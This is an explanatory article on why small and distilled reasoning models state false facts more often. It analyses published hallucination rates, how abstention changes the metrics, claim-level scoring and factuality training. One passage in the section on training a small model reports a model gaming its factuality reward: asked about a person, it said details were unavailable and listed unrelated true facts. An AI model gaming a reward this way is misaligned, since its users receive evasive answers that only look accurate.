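# Hallucination in small and distilled reasoning models

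## Small reasoning models and the reports of invented facts

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Small reasoning models do well in mathematics and programming, but in several tests they have stated false facts more often than larger models. OpenAI (2025) released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025 with a system card, a document about their safety. It reported that o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 48% on questions about people, compared with 33% for the larger o3 and 16% for the older o1. A month later, in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answered factual questions less accurately than the models they started from.

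These two findings measure different things. OpenAI counted false answers on a test it has not published, while Yao and colleagues counted correct answers on public tests. The number of correct answers can fall because a model makes more false statements, refuses more often, or produces a chain of thought that never reaches an answer.

The effect needs explaining, but not every small reasoning model fits the pattern. In January 2025, OpenAI (2025) tested an earlier small reasoning model, o3-mini, on the same questions about people. Its hallucination rate was 14.8%, slightly below the figure later given for o1. The highest rate in that comparison, 52.4%, came from a model without reasoning training, which is labelled GPT-4o-mini in the results table but GPT-4o in the accompanying text.

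### How developers make a reasoning model

All language models start with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from this stage. Reasoning training comes afterwards. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, distinguish it from the older technique of adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, because a reasoning model produces its reasoning trace, the text before the final answer, without being asked. They also see no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models. Because a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart (the model from which it was made, or the same model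 with reasoning switched off) can share size and architecture, comparing them isolates much of what the training did.

Yao and colleagues sort the training into three routes.

Some developers train reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example texts, in this case long reasoning traces. In RL on outcomes, the model then attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of response that ended correctly more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version with four stages: SFT on thousands of example traces, a round of RL, more SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and a second round of RL. Yao and colleagues place Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in the same group.

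DeepSeek trained a sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone and no example traces. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A simple program checked the final answer against the correct one, or ran the code against tests, and a further reward covered the format of the response. The reward did not depend on whether the intermediate steps were true. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer. DeepSeek acknowledges that this narrow training left R1-Zero limited in open-domain question answering, the kind of task where invented facts turn up.

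Some small reasoning models are trained by imitation alone. The developer fine-tunes a small model on traces written by a larger one, the teacher, with no RL afterwards. This is much cheaper, and DeepSeek used it to produce its distilled models. DeepSeek built them from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, so they started with the facts those models had learned in pre-training, not DeepSeek-R1's.

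OpenAI discloses little about how it trained its o-series models beyond its use of large-scale RL on chains of thought. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI no credit on disclosure of the stages of training or of any model from which the released one derives. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether o4-mini, the best-known case of the effect, learned from a larger teacher, which makes it poor evidence about the effect's cause.

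### What "small" means

Researchers measure model size in parameters but use different cutoffs for small models. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) classes models of 2 to 4 billion parameters as small and 7 to 12 billion as mid-size. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucination in code, sets the limit for small at 7 billion. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, compares a smaller group of 8 to 32 billion with large proprietary systems.

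A distilled model's size is best judged against its teacher's. *AraReasoner* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models in Arabic, lists the versions based on Qwen at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, the model family from which DeepSeek-R1 was developed. Yao and colleagues also tested distilled Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion model is not small in absolute terms, but it is about a tenth of the teacher's size.

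OpenAI does not publish the size of its mini models. It describes o4-mini as one of its smaller reasoning models, so any argument that o4-mini's size causes its errors has to rely on the company's word. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives total parameter counts of 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion for two models that anyone can download. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, so they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion of those parameters, respectively, to produce each token.

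The two models' scores also show why small reasoning models attract interest. At the longest reasoning setting and without tools, the smaller model scored 92.1% on the 2024 AIME problems and the larger one 95.8%. On GPQA Diamond, whose difficult science questions demand more knowledge, they scored 71.5% and 80.1%, a gap that OpenAI attributes to the smaller model's size. A long reasoning trace can supply the intermediate results of a calculation, but it is much less clear how it could supply a prizewinner's name that the model did not learn in pre-training.

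### Hallucination and its neighbours

Wang and colleagues define hallucination as a response that appears coherent and plausible but is inconsistent with the input, the context or the facts. This definition covers two failures with different causes.

One kind of hallucination is an error of recall, made when a model has no source text and must answer from stored knowledge, meaning the facts it can produce from its parameters. The reports about o4-mini and the distilled models concern this kind. The other kind is an error against a supplied document, as when a model summarises a contract and adds a clause that the contract does not contain. A model with little stored knowledge might still read a document well, but a model that reads well can still invent facts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3, given a context of 128,000 tokens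 (the word-pieces that models process), read documents correctly for 88.3% of the relevant questions but made up information in 30.4% of the cases where the question concerned something that did not exist.

A football question in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the remaining terms. The question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a model that names him without looking anything up shows stored knowledge. Answering "Virgil van Dijk" is a hallucination. Saying "I don't know the answer to that question" or suggesting an internet search is an abstention. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as wrong, because the addition contradicts the correct answer even though it is hedged.

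Short-answer tests of this sort count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so a date that is one day off is scored the same as an invented person. This matters because about a third of the answers in the set that includes the football question are dates.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model states 75% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about 75 of them should be correct. A badly calibrated model may have the same stored knowledge as a well calibrated one, but its users can't rely on its stated confidence to judge which answers are likely to be correct.

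### Three sets of questions

The football question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI. Each question has a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks which American television station first aired a Canadian reality series. The question writers saw four responses from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. For most of the time the team was collecting questions, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4, but it later replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to keep the set informative about smaller models. A second person answered each question independently, and the team dropped those on which the two disagreed. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are still faulty.

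Because of this selection, an error rate on SimpleQA does not estimate how often a model errs in everyday use. The set is also almost too hard to show changes in small models. None of the models of up to 32 billion parameters that Yao and colleagues tested, with or without reasoning, reached 10% correct. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost nearly half its correct answers after distillation, but its score fell by only 3.3 points, from 7.2% to 3.9%.

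Scores on TriviaQA have more room to fall. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and paired each question with about six documents in which a system was to find the answer. The questions often contain several clues. One describes a wartime campaign in the Aegean and asks which 1961 commando film it inspired (*The Guns of Navarone*). Yao and colleagues gave the models 17,944 of the questions without the documents, so that the test measured recall instead of reading. The same Llama model scored 63.2% before distillation and 47.2% after. This 16-point drop is much larger, and it occurred on typical quiz questions, so the loss is not confined to obscure facts.

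The 48% figure comes from PersonQA, the test about which the least is known. OpenAI describes it as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people, designed to elicit hallucinations. A few days after the release of o4-mini, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that he could find no further details of the test, and doubted that the rise from o1 to o3 deserved the headlines it was getting. Outsiders cannot see which people the questions concern or rerun the test on models of known size, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing OpenAI's models with one another.

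### Four explanations

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to a lack of stored knowledge, writing that it was expected because "smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". The high rate for GPT-4o-mini, a small model with no reasoning training, fits this explanation well. The explanation does not cover why o3 had twice the rate of o1, and OpenAI did not claim that it did.

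Reasoning training may itself do damage, in which case a reasoning model should do worse than its non-reasoning counterpart of the same size. Yao and colleagues found this for most models trained by RL alone and, on average across the two question sets, for every model trained by imitation alone. Models trained with SFT and then RL did better than their counterparts. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but say it is still debated whether this includes models trained with SFT and then RL.

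A distilled model has far fewer facts to draw on than its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, while the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from it answered 5.2%. A trace that recalls a fact and builds on it is sound when the teacher writes it, but a student trained to reproduce such traces may learn the confident manner of recall without having the fact. This mechanism is a hypothesis, and a drop in accuracy after distillation does not confirm it by itself, since other side effects of the fine-tuning could cause the same drop.

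The remaining explanation is that the models abstain less often. A model that abstains less will give more wrong answers, and probably a few more right ones, even if its stored knowledge doesn't change. OpenAI observed something like this in o3, which made more accurate claims than o1 and also more inaccurate ones. The results for the two small models also fit this explanation. On PersonQA, o3-mini answered 21.7% of questions correctly and o4-mini 36%, yet o3-mini's hallucination rate was less than a third of o4-mini's. A shortage of facts cannot explain that difference, because o3-mini gave fewer correct answers.

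## How answering more often changes a hallucination rate

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini also differed in how many of the questions about people they tried to answer. A model that abstains from most questions makes few mistakes, even if it can recall little. A hallucination rate therefore depends on both how much a model can recall and how readily it answers, and the tester's choice of denominator affects how much each factor counts.

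### Four measures from the same responses

Let c be the share of questions a model answers correctly, w the share it answers wrongly and a the share on which it abstains. The three shares add up to 1, and the attempt rate is c + w. Researchers combine these shares into at least four measures and call more than one of them the "hallucination rate".

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
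| Overall error rate | w | If someone asks every question in the set, how often do they get a false answer? |
| Error rate when answering | w/(c + w) | When the model gives an answer, how often is it false? |
| Error rate when not correct | w/(w + a) | When the model fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a false one instead of abstaining? |
| Net score | c − w | By how much do right answers outnumber wrong ones? |

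All four assume one checkable answer per question, so a long biography with dozens of claims needs a different kind of count.

A hypothetical model can recall the answers to 40 questions out of 100. It can abstain or guess on the other 60, and one in ten of its guesses is right. The next table shows results for this model as it guesses more, and adds a weaker model that recalls only 20 answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate when answering | Error rate when not correct | Net score |
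|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls 40, never guesses | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% | +40 |
| Recalls 40, guesses half the time | 43 | 27 | 30 | 39% | 47% | +16 |
| Recalls 40, always guesses | 46 | 54 | 0 | 54% | 100% | −8 |
| Recalls 20, guesses half the time | 24 | 36 | 40 | 60% | 47% | −12 |

The model that recalls 40 answers gives six more correct answers and 54 more wrong ones if it always guesses when it can't recall the answer. Its stored knowledge doesn't change, but a test that reported only accuracy would show an improvement.

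The two models that guess half the time have the same error rate when not correct, although one recalls twice as much as the other. Suppose a model recalls a share k of the answers, guesses on a share g of the rest, and gets a share r of its guesses right. Then the share of wrong answers is w = (1 − k)g(1 − r), and the share of abstentions is a = (1 − k)(1 − g). Dividing w by w + a cancels the factor 1 − k and leaves g(1 − r)/(1 − gr). Under these assumptions, the error rate when not correct depends only on how often the model guesses and how often its guesses are right, not on how much it recalls. Real models also produce some false "facts" with no sign of doubt, and a model can't abstain on those by guessing less.

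The overall error rate can also be written as (1 − c) × w/(w + a), the share of questions the model does not answer correctly multiplied by its error rate when not correct. When one model has a higher overall error rate than another, comparing the two factors shows whether it failed on more questions or abstained on fewer of its failures.

### What OpenAI's figures imply

OpenAI published an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each of three reasoning models on SimpleQA and PersonQA.

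| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's PersonQA results to its smaller store of knowledge and o3's to its tendency to make more claims overall. The company considered the difference between o3 and o1 on SimpleQA minor and called for more research into the cause.

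The card describes the hallucination rate only as "how often the model hallucinated" and does not state the denominator. We first assume that both published figures are shares of all questions and calculate the other PersonQA measures from them. OpenAI did not publish any of the figures in the next table. We calculated the o3-mini row from the 21.7% accuracy and 14.8% hallucination rate in OpenAI's earlier card for that model.

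| Model | Attempt rate | Error rate when answering | Error rate when not correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92% | 36% | 80% | +26 |
| o4-mini | 84% | 57% | 75% | −12 |
| o1 | 63% | 25% | 30% | +31 |
| o3-mini | 37% | 41% | 19% | +7 |

Whether o3 or o4-mini hallucinates more depends on the measure. o4-mini has the higher error rate across all questions and across the questions it answered, but o3 has the higher error rate across the questions it did not answer correctly. When o3 did not give the right name or date, it gave a wrong one about four times in five instead of leaving the question unanswered.

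If OpenAI's hallucination rate is instead a share of attempted questions, it implies fewer wrong answers and more abstentions. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, o3 then gave a wrong answer to about 71%, o4-mini to 52% and o1 to 17%, and abstained on the rest. By this measure, o4-mini still looks better than o3.

Both calculations treat accuracy as a share of all questions, which fits OpenAI's description of the metric ("did the model answer the question correctly"). But the card also says PersonQA measures accuracy on attempted answers. If that is literally true, and the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, then o3 gave wrong answers to about 63% of the questions it didn't get right, and o4-mini to about 66%, so the reversal disappears. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of abstentions. It also doesn't report the number of questions or a margin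 of error for PersonQA, so a five-point gap between two models may be noise.

#### Less knowledge or more answers

On the reading used in the table, the comparison with o3 fits OpenAI's explanation that o4-mini hallucinates more because it has less stored knowledge. o4-mini failed to answer 64% of the questions about people correctly, compared with 41% for o3. On the questions it failed, o4-mini stated something false slightly less often than o3 did, so its higher overall error rate comes entirely from failing more questions.

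On SimpleQA, accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100% for o3 and 99% for o4-mini, so both models answered almost every question. The 28-point gap between their hallucination rates nearly equals the gap in their accuracy.

o3 correctly answered more of the questions about people than o1 did, 59% compared with 47%, so a lack of knowledge can't account for its doubled hallucination rate. o3 abstained on 8% of the questions and o1 on 37%. That 29-point difference consists of 12 more points of correct answers and 17 more of wrong ones. If the two models did equally well on the questions o1 attempted, about 41% of o3's additional answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers o1 gave. o3 may have attempted harder questions that o1 left alone, but confirming this would require results for individual questions.

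The effect looked minor on SimpleQA because o1 already answered about 91% of the questions, which left o3 little room to answer more. Compared with o1, o3 answered two percentage points more of the questions correctly and seven points more incorrectly.

#### The low rate of o3-mini

OpenAI left o3-mini out of its April 2025 table, although it is the most useful comparison for o4-mini. o3-mini answered only 22% of the questions about people correctly, fewer than any of the other three models. It still had the lowest hallucination rate, because it attempted so few questions. It attempted about 37% of them if the published rate is a share of all questions, or about 25% if the rate is a share of attempts.

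If o3-mini had given a false answer in 75% of its failures, as o4-mini did, its overall error rate would have been close to 59% instead of 14.8%. The two small models' error rates therefore differ mostly because o4-mini answered more readily. A user who asked both models the same questions would still have received far fewer false answers from o3-mini, and a smaller share of its answers would have been false. But the user would also have received fewer correct answers, and no answer to most questions.

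Results for two other models in OpenAI's card for o3-mini suggest that neither small size nor reasoning training determines the hallucination rate. The older o1-mini had an accuracy of 19.6%, nearly the same as o3-mini's, but its hallucination rate of 27.4% was almost twice as high. Together, these rates mean it attempted 47% of the questions. The model without reasoning training, which OpenAI labelled inconsistently, attempted about 81%, more than either reasoning model, and 65% of its answers were false.

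These comparisons are limited because the figures for o3-mini and o4-mini come from separate system cards released three months apart, and OpenAI notes that results for models already in use can shift as it updates them. OpenAI also has not explained what it changed between the two models.

### A test that invites models to abstain

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built a larger test with a public denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The topics are closer to professional work than to quizzes. To answer one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. For another, it must name the county where a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas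 court case was located.

A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, revised those that were ambiguous and discarded those it could not repair. Artificial Analysis then tested them on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. The error rates, like SimpleQA's, therefore do not estimate how often models make errors in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that the wording may favour models related to GPT-5 and that all the questions are in English.

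Models answer without search or documents. The instructions tell them to give only the answer, or to say they do not know it, because that is better than giving a wrong answer. OpenAI does not disclose whether its PersonQA instructions also let models say they do not know, and this could easily affect a model's attempt rate.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it lacks the decimal place, and 28.0 is incorrect. Under the grading instructions, a response counts as not attempted if it states that the model does not know, even if it then suggests two possible names. The version number "1.5" counts as incorrect when the reference answer is "1.5.0".

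Artificial Analysis reports three results from these grades. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. Its hallucination rate is the error rate when not correct, except that the denominator also includes partially correct answers, so a vague answer graded partially correct lowers the rate just as an abstention does. The Omniscience Index is the net score multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

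Under the net score, a guess raises a model's expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This removes the reward for guessing that plain accuracy creates, but it favours abstaining. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original comparison. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for each wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

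### Accuracy grows with size, but reliability may not

At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a positive score. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting each answered 39% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for Claude, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a better net score than GPT-5 despite giving fewer than half as many correct answers. It answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. Haiku's net score was therefore around −6, and GPT-5's was around −10.

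Jackson and colleagues compared the results with parameter counts for open-weight models. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall, and size alone was a poor guide to the net score. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and a 49-billion-parameter model from the same company each scored higher than some models of similar or larger size.

The pattern also held among very large models. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), lists Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 as the most accurate downloadable models. But Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was lower, at 51%.

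These results support one of the two claims in OpenAI's sentence about o4-mini, that smaller models have less world knowledge. They do not show that smaller models must therefore hallucinate more, at least when the instructions invite them to abstain and the measure is the error rate when not correct. By overall error rate, a small model starts at a disadvantage because it can go wrong on more questions.

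### Very small models with very low rates

On 5 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. This one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese group OpenBMB was running without reasoning.

The model achieved this by abstaining on the vast majority of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), which gives its net score as −1. The article does not state the model's accuracy, but a hallucination rate of 1% means that about 1% of its responses were wrong, so with a net score of −1 it can have answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

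Other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 0.8B, also without reasoning, scored lowest. To score −89, a model must answer at least 89% of the questions incorrectly and can answer at most about 5.5% correctly. The two models' accuracy can therefore differ by only a few percentage points, even though their net scores are 88 points apart.

The 1% figure misled at least one reader. On MiniCPM5-1B's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked how the model could beat far larger systems and called it almost an ideal engine for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB replied that many of the questions were beyond a model of this size, and that frequent refusals could produce a low hallucination rate even without strong recall. It advised reading the rate together with the answer rate and accuracy, and said this was why it had not advertised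 the result.

MiniCPM5-2B, a somewhat larger relative with 2.6 billion parameters, shows that a small model that reasons before answering can also have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of the full set correctly. Its hallucination rate was 22% and its net score was −12. Qwen3.5 9B, a reasoning model more than three times its size, answered 16% correctly but scored −53, and the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable gpt-oss models scored −63.

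The gap between Qwen3.5 9B and MiniCPM5-2B depends heavily on which error rate is used. Based on its accuracy and net score, Qwen3.5 9B must have answered about 69% of the questions wrongly, so its error rate when not correct is about 82%, nearly four times that of MiniCPM5-2B. The error rates when answering are much closer, at about 81% for Qwen3.5 9B and 72% for MiniCPM5-2B. MiniCPM5-2B abstained far more often, but it was still usually wrong when it answered these difficult questions. The error rate when answering is the more useful measure for deciding whether to believe a particular answer, but Artificial Analysis does not report it as a headline figure.

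### The standings on version 1.1

Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. The company removed saturated questions, which models had come to answer too well for the results to be informative, and most models' scores fell as a result. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so a lower score on version 1.1 does not mean that a model became less reliable.

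On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the new version, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

A model at the top of the table can be accurate and still have a high hallucination rate. Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer only 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to only about 5% of the questions. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but abstained on most of the rest. Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% but was not in the top three by net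 score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model intelligence. Out of 100 points, a model can earn up to 10 for its accuracy on the test and up to 5 for one minus its hallucination rate. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would still receive the full 5 points.

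## Counting false claims in long answers and summaries

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, and models differ in how many claims they make. Researchers therefore score long answers by counting claims.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A language model first splits the answer into the smallest statements that someone could check separately. For example, the made-up sentence "She was born in Lyon in 1931 and designed the city's concert hall" contains three claims, about an architect's birthplace, her birth year and a building she designed. A program then searches for evidence on each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. VeriScore, one such automatic scorer, searches Google, and if it finds nothing about a true but obscure fact, that claim counts against the answer.

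Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and the level of detail is the number of supported claims. One minus precision corresponds to the error rate among the short questions a model answers. Neither measure accounts for what the model leaves out.

The next table shows three possible biographies of the architect, with invented numbers.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Precision |
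|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| One paragraph | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| One page | 50 | 39 | 11 | 78% |

The page contains 23 more true claims than the paragraph and nearly three times as many false ones, yet its precision is only two points lower. The single sentence has perfect precision because it makes very few claims.

Some tests instead count the responses that contain at least one false claim. This measure rises with response length even if precision stays the same. If every claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 10% of five-claim responses and 33% of twenty-claim responses will contain an error.

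### Lower precision in two reasoning models

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. It uses VeriScore to score their answers to six sets of open-ended prompts. One set asks for biographies of 183 people named on Wikipedia, and another contains 532 difficult requests from real conversations with chatbots.

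Both reasoning models were less precise on all six sets. The table gives the averages and the results for biographies, the set closest to OpenAI's questions about people. It also includes the small Llama model that Chen and colleagues later trained.

| Model | Average precision | Supported claims per answer | Precision on biographies | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 26.5% | 10.1 |
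| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 15.5% | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 39.8% | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 31.8% | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 23.5 | 25.9% | 10.3 |

On average, QwQ made more true claims than Qwen2.5 but also many more false ones, so part of its loss of precision may come from longer answers. In the biographies, however, its precision was 11 points lower than Qwen2.5's, and it added less than one true claim per biography. Dividing the supported claims by the precision gives roughly 69 claims per biography for QwQ and 38 for Qwen2.5, which suggests that nearly all of QwQ's additional claims were unsupported.

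R1 apparently wrote false claims where V3 wrote true ones. It gave fewer true claims than V3 on average, and the same rough division puts the two models' total claims at about 60 and 56 per answer, too close to tell apart by this method. Longer answers can't explain R1's result, because only adding claims to V3's answers would have kept the true ones.

This seems to conflict with the short-answer results of Yao and colleagues, who found that models trained with SFT and then RL, a group that includes R1, answered more accurately than their counterparts. But a model may recall the answer to a direct question and still make up details it can't recall when writing a long answer, so higher accuracy on short questions does not guarantee better long answers.

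Size mattered somewhat among the non-reasoning models. Average precision was ten points higher for the 671-billion-parameter V3 than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, although these models also differ in developer and training data. The gap between V3 and R1, which have the same number of parameters, was just as large. QwQ was less precise than Llama despite being four times its size.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which of two responses followed the request better. It chose QwQ's answers over Qwen2.5's in 68% of cases and R1's over V3's in 55%. A developer who relied on such comparisons alone could easily mistake the less factual model for the better one.

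### Training a small model to write factual answers

Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and programming, which gives little weight to factuality. They turned the Llama model into a reasoning model using a reward for factual long answers, but did not test their explanation by retraining R1 or QwQ.

For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, the reward is

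R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ applies to detail and μ to this comparison. A response in the wrong format receives −1.

Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero and removes the advantage of very short answers. The architect's one-sentence biography would score 2/3, or 0.67, on the first term, while the paragraph and the page would each score about 0.76. An answer with no claims scores 0, the same as one whose claims are all false, so this term gives no credit for abstaining.

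The last term includes a comparison because a model can raise precision and detail by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

For SFT, the Llama model wrote ten responses with reasoning traces to each of about 3,000 synthetic questions, and Chen and colleagues kept the response with the highest precision as the example to imitate. In the RL stage that followed, the model wrote four responses to each of about 4,000 other questions, and training favoured those whose reward exceeded the average of the four. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check a response, far too slow for RL, so the team built a version that took less than five seconds.

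The table shows the trained model's results for each choice of reward, again averaged over the six sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained Llama's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
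| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the lowest win rate, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues chose the model trained on precision and the comparison (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) as their main one. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the untrained model and 23% more supported ones, so it did not become more precise merely by writing less.

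An offline method, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses collected beforehand, reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%.

The main model's precision was 13 points higher than that of V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters. Neither a small size nor a long reasoning trace therefore makes low precision inevitable, at least on this measure. The comparison favours the trained model, because its reward came from a faster version of the same scorer. Chen and colleagues used different language models to run VeriScore in training and in the final evaluation, but no human checked the claims. Their main comparison also lacks a model trained on the same reward without a reasoning trace, so it does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

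### True additions to a summary

A model writing a summary has the facts in front of it, so gaps in its stored knowledge should matter less. Vectara, which sells hallucination detection and other tools for answering questions from documents, tested this setting in early 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. It asked both models to summarise articles and scored the results with its own detector, HHEM, a trained model that rates how well the article supports each summary on a scale from 0 to 1. HHEM flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's.

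The size of that gap depends on the detector. When Vectara used pairs of general-purpose language models as judges, R1's rate fell to between 3.1% and 4.4%, and V3's to between 2.0% and 3.0%. R1 still did worse, but by a little over one percentage point instead of ten. For OpenAI's models, the detectors disagreed on which did worse. HHEM gave the reasoning model o1 a higher rate than GPT-4o, 2.4% compared with 1.5%, but every pair of judges gave o1 the lower rate. Vectara concluded that it was too early to blame reasoning models in general.

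Vectara then tried to separate R1's reasoning from the rest of the model. In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, it copied R1's reasoning traces into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write summaries from them. In another version, it told V3 to think step by step.

| Model and prompt | Summaries flagged by HHEM |
|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% |
| V3 | 3.9% |
| V3 with R1's reasoning | 3.3% |
| V3 told to think step by step | 1.5% |

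If the content of R1's reasoning caused the errors, V3 should have made more of them after reading it. Its rate fell slightly instead, so Vectara inferred that reasoning was probably not the main cause. The drop means little, because it would amount to about six summaries on the roughly 1,000 articles in Vectara's test set at the time. But V3's rate was still far below R1's 14.3%, which suggests that the difference lies in how R1 turns its reasoning into a summary. Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, told the news outlet Semafor that DeepSeek's fine-tuning was at fault because it added reasoning without preserving other abilities.

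The experiment does not rule out reasoning training as a cause of hallucination, though. V3 read the traces without the training that taught R1 to write them, and that training could also have changed how R1 writes final answers.

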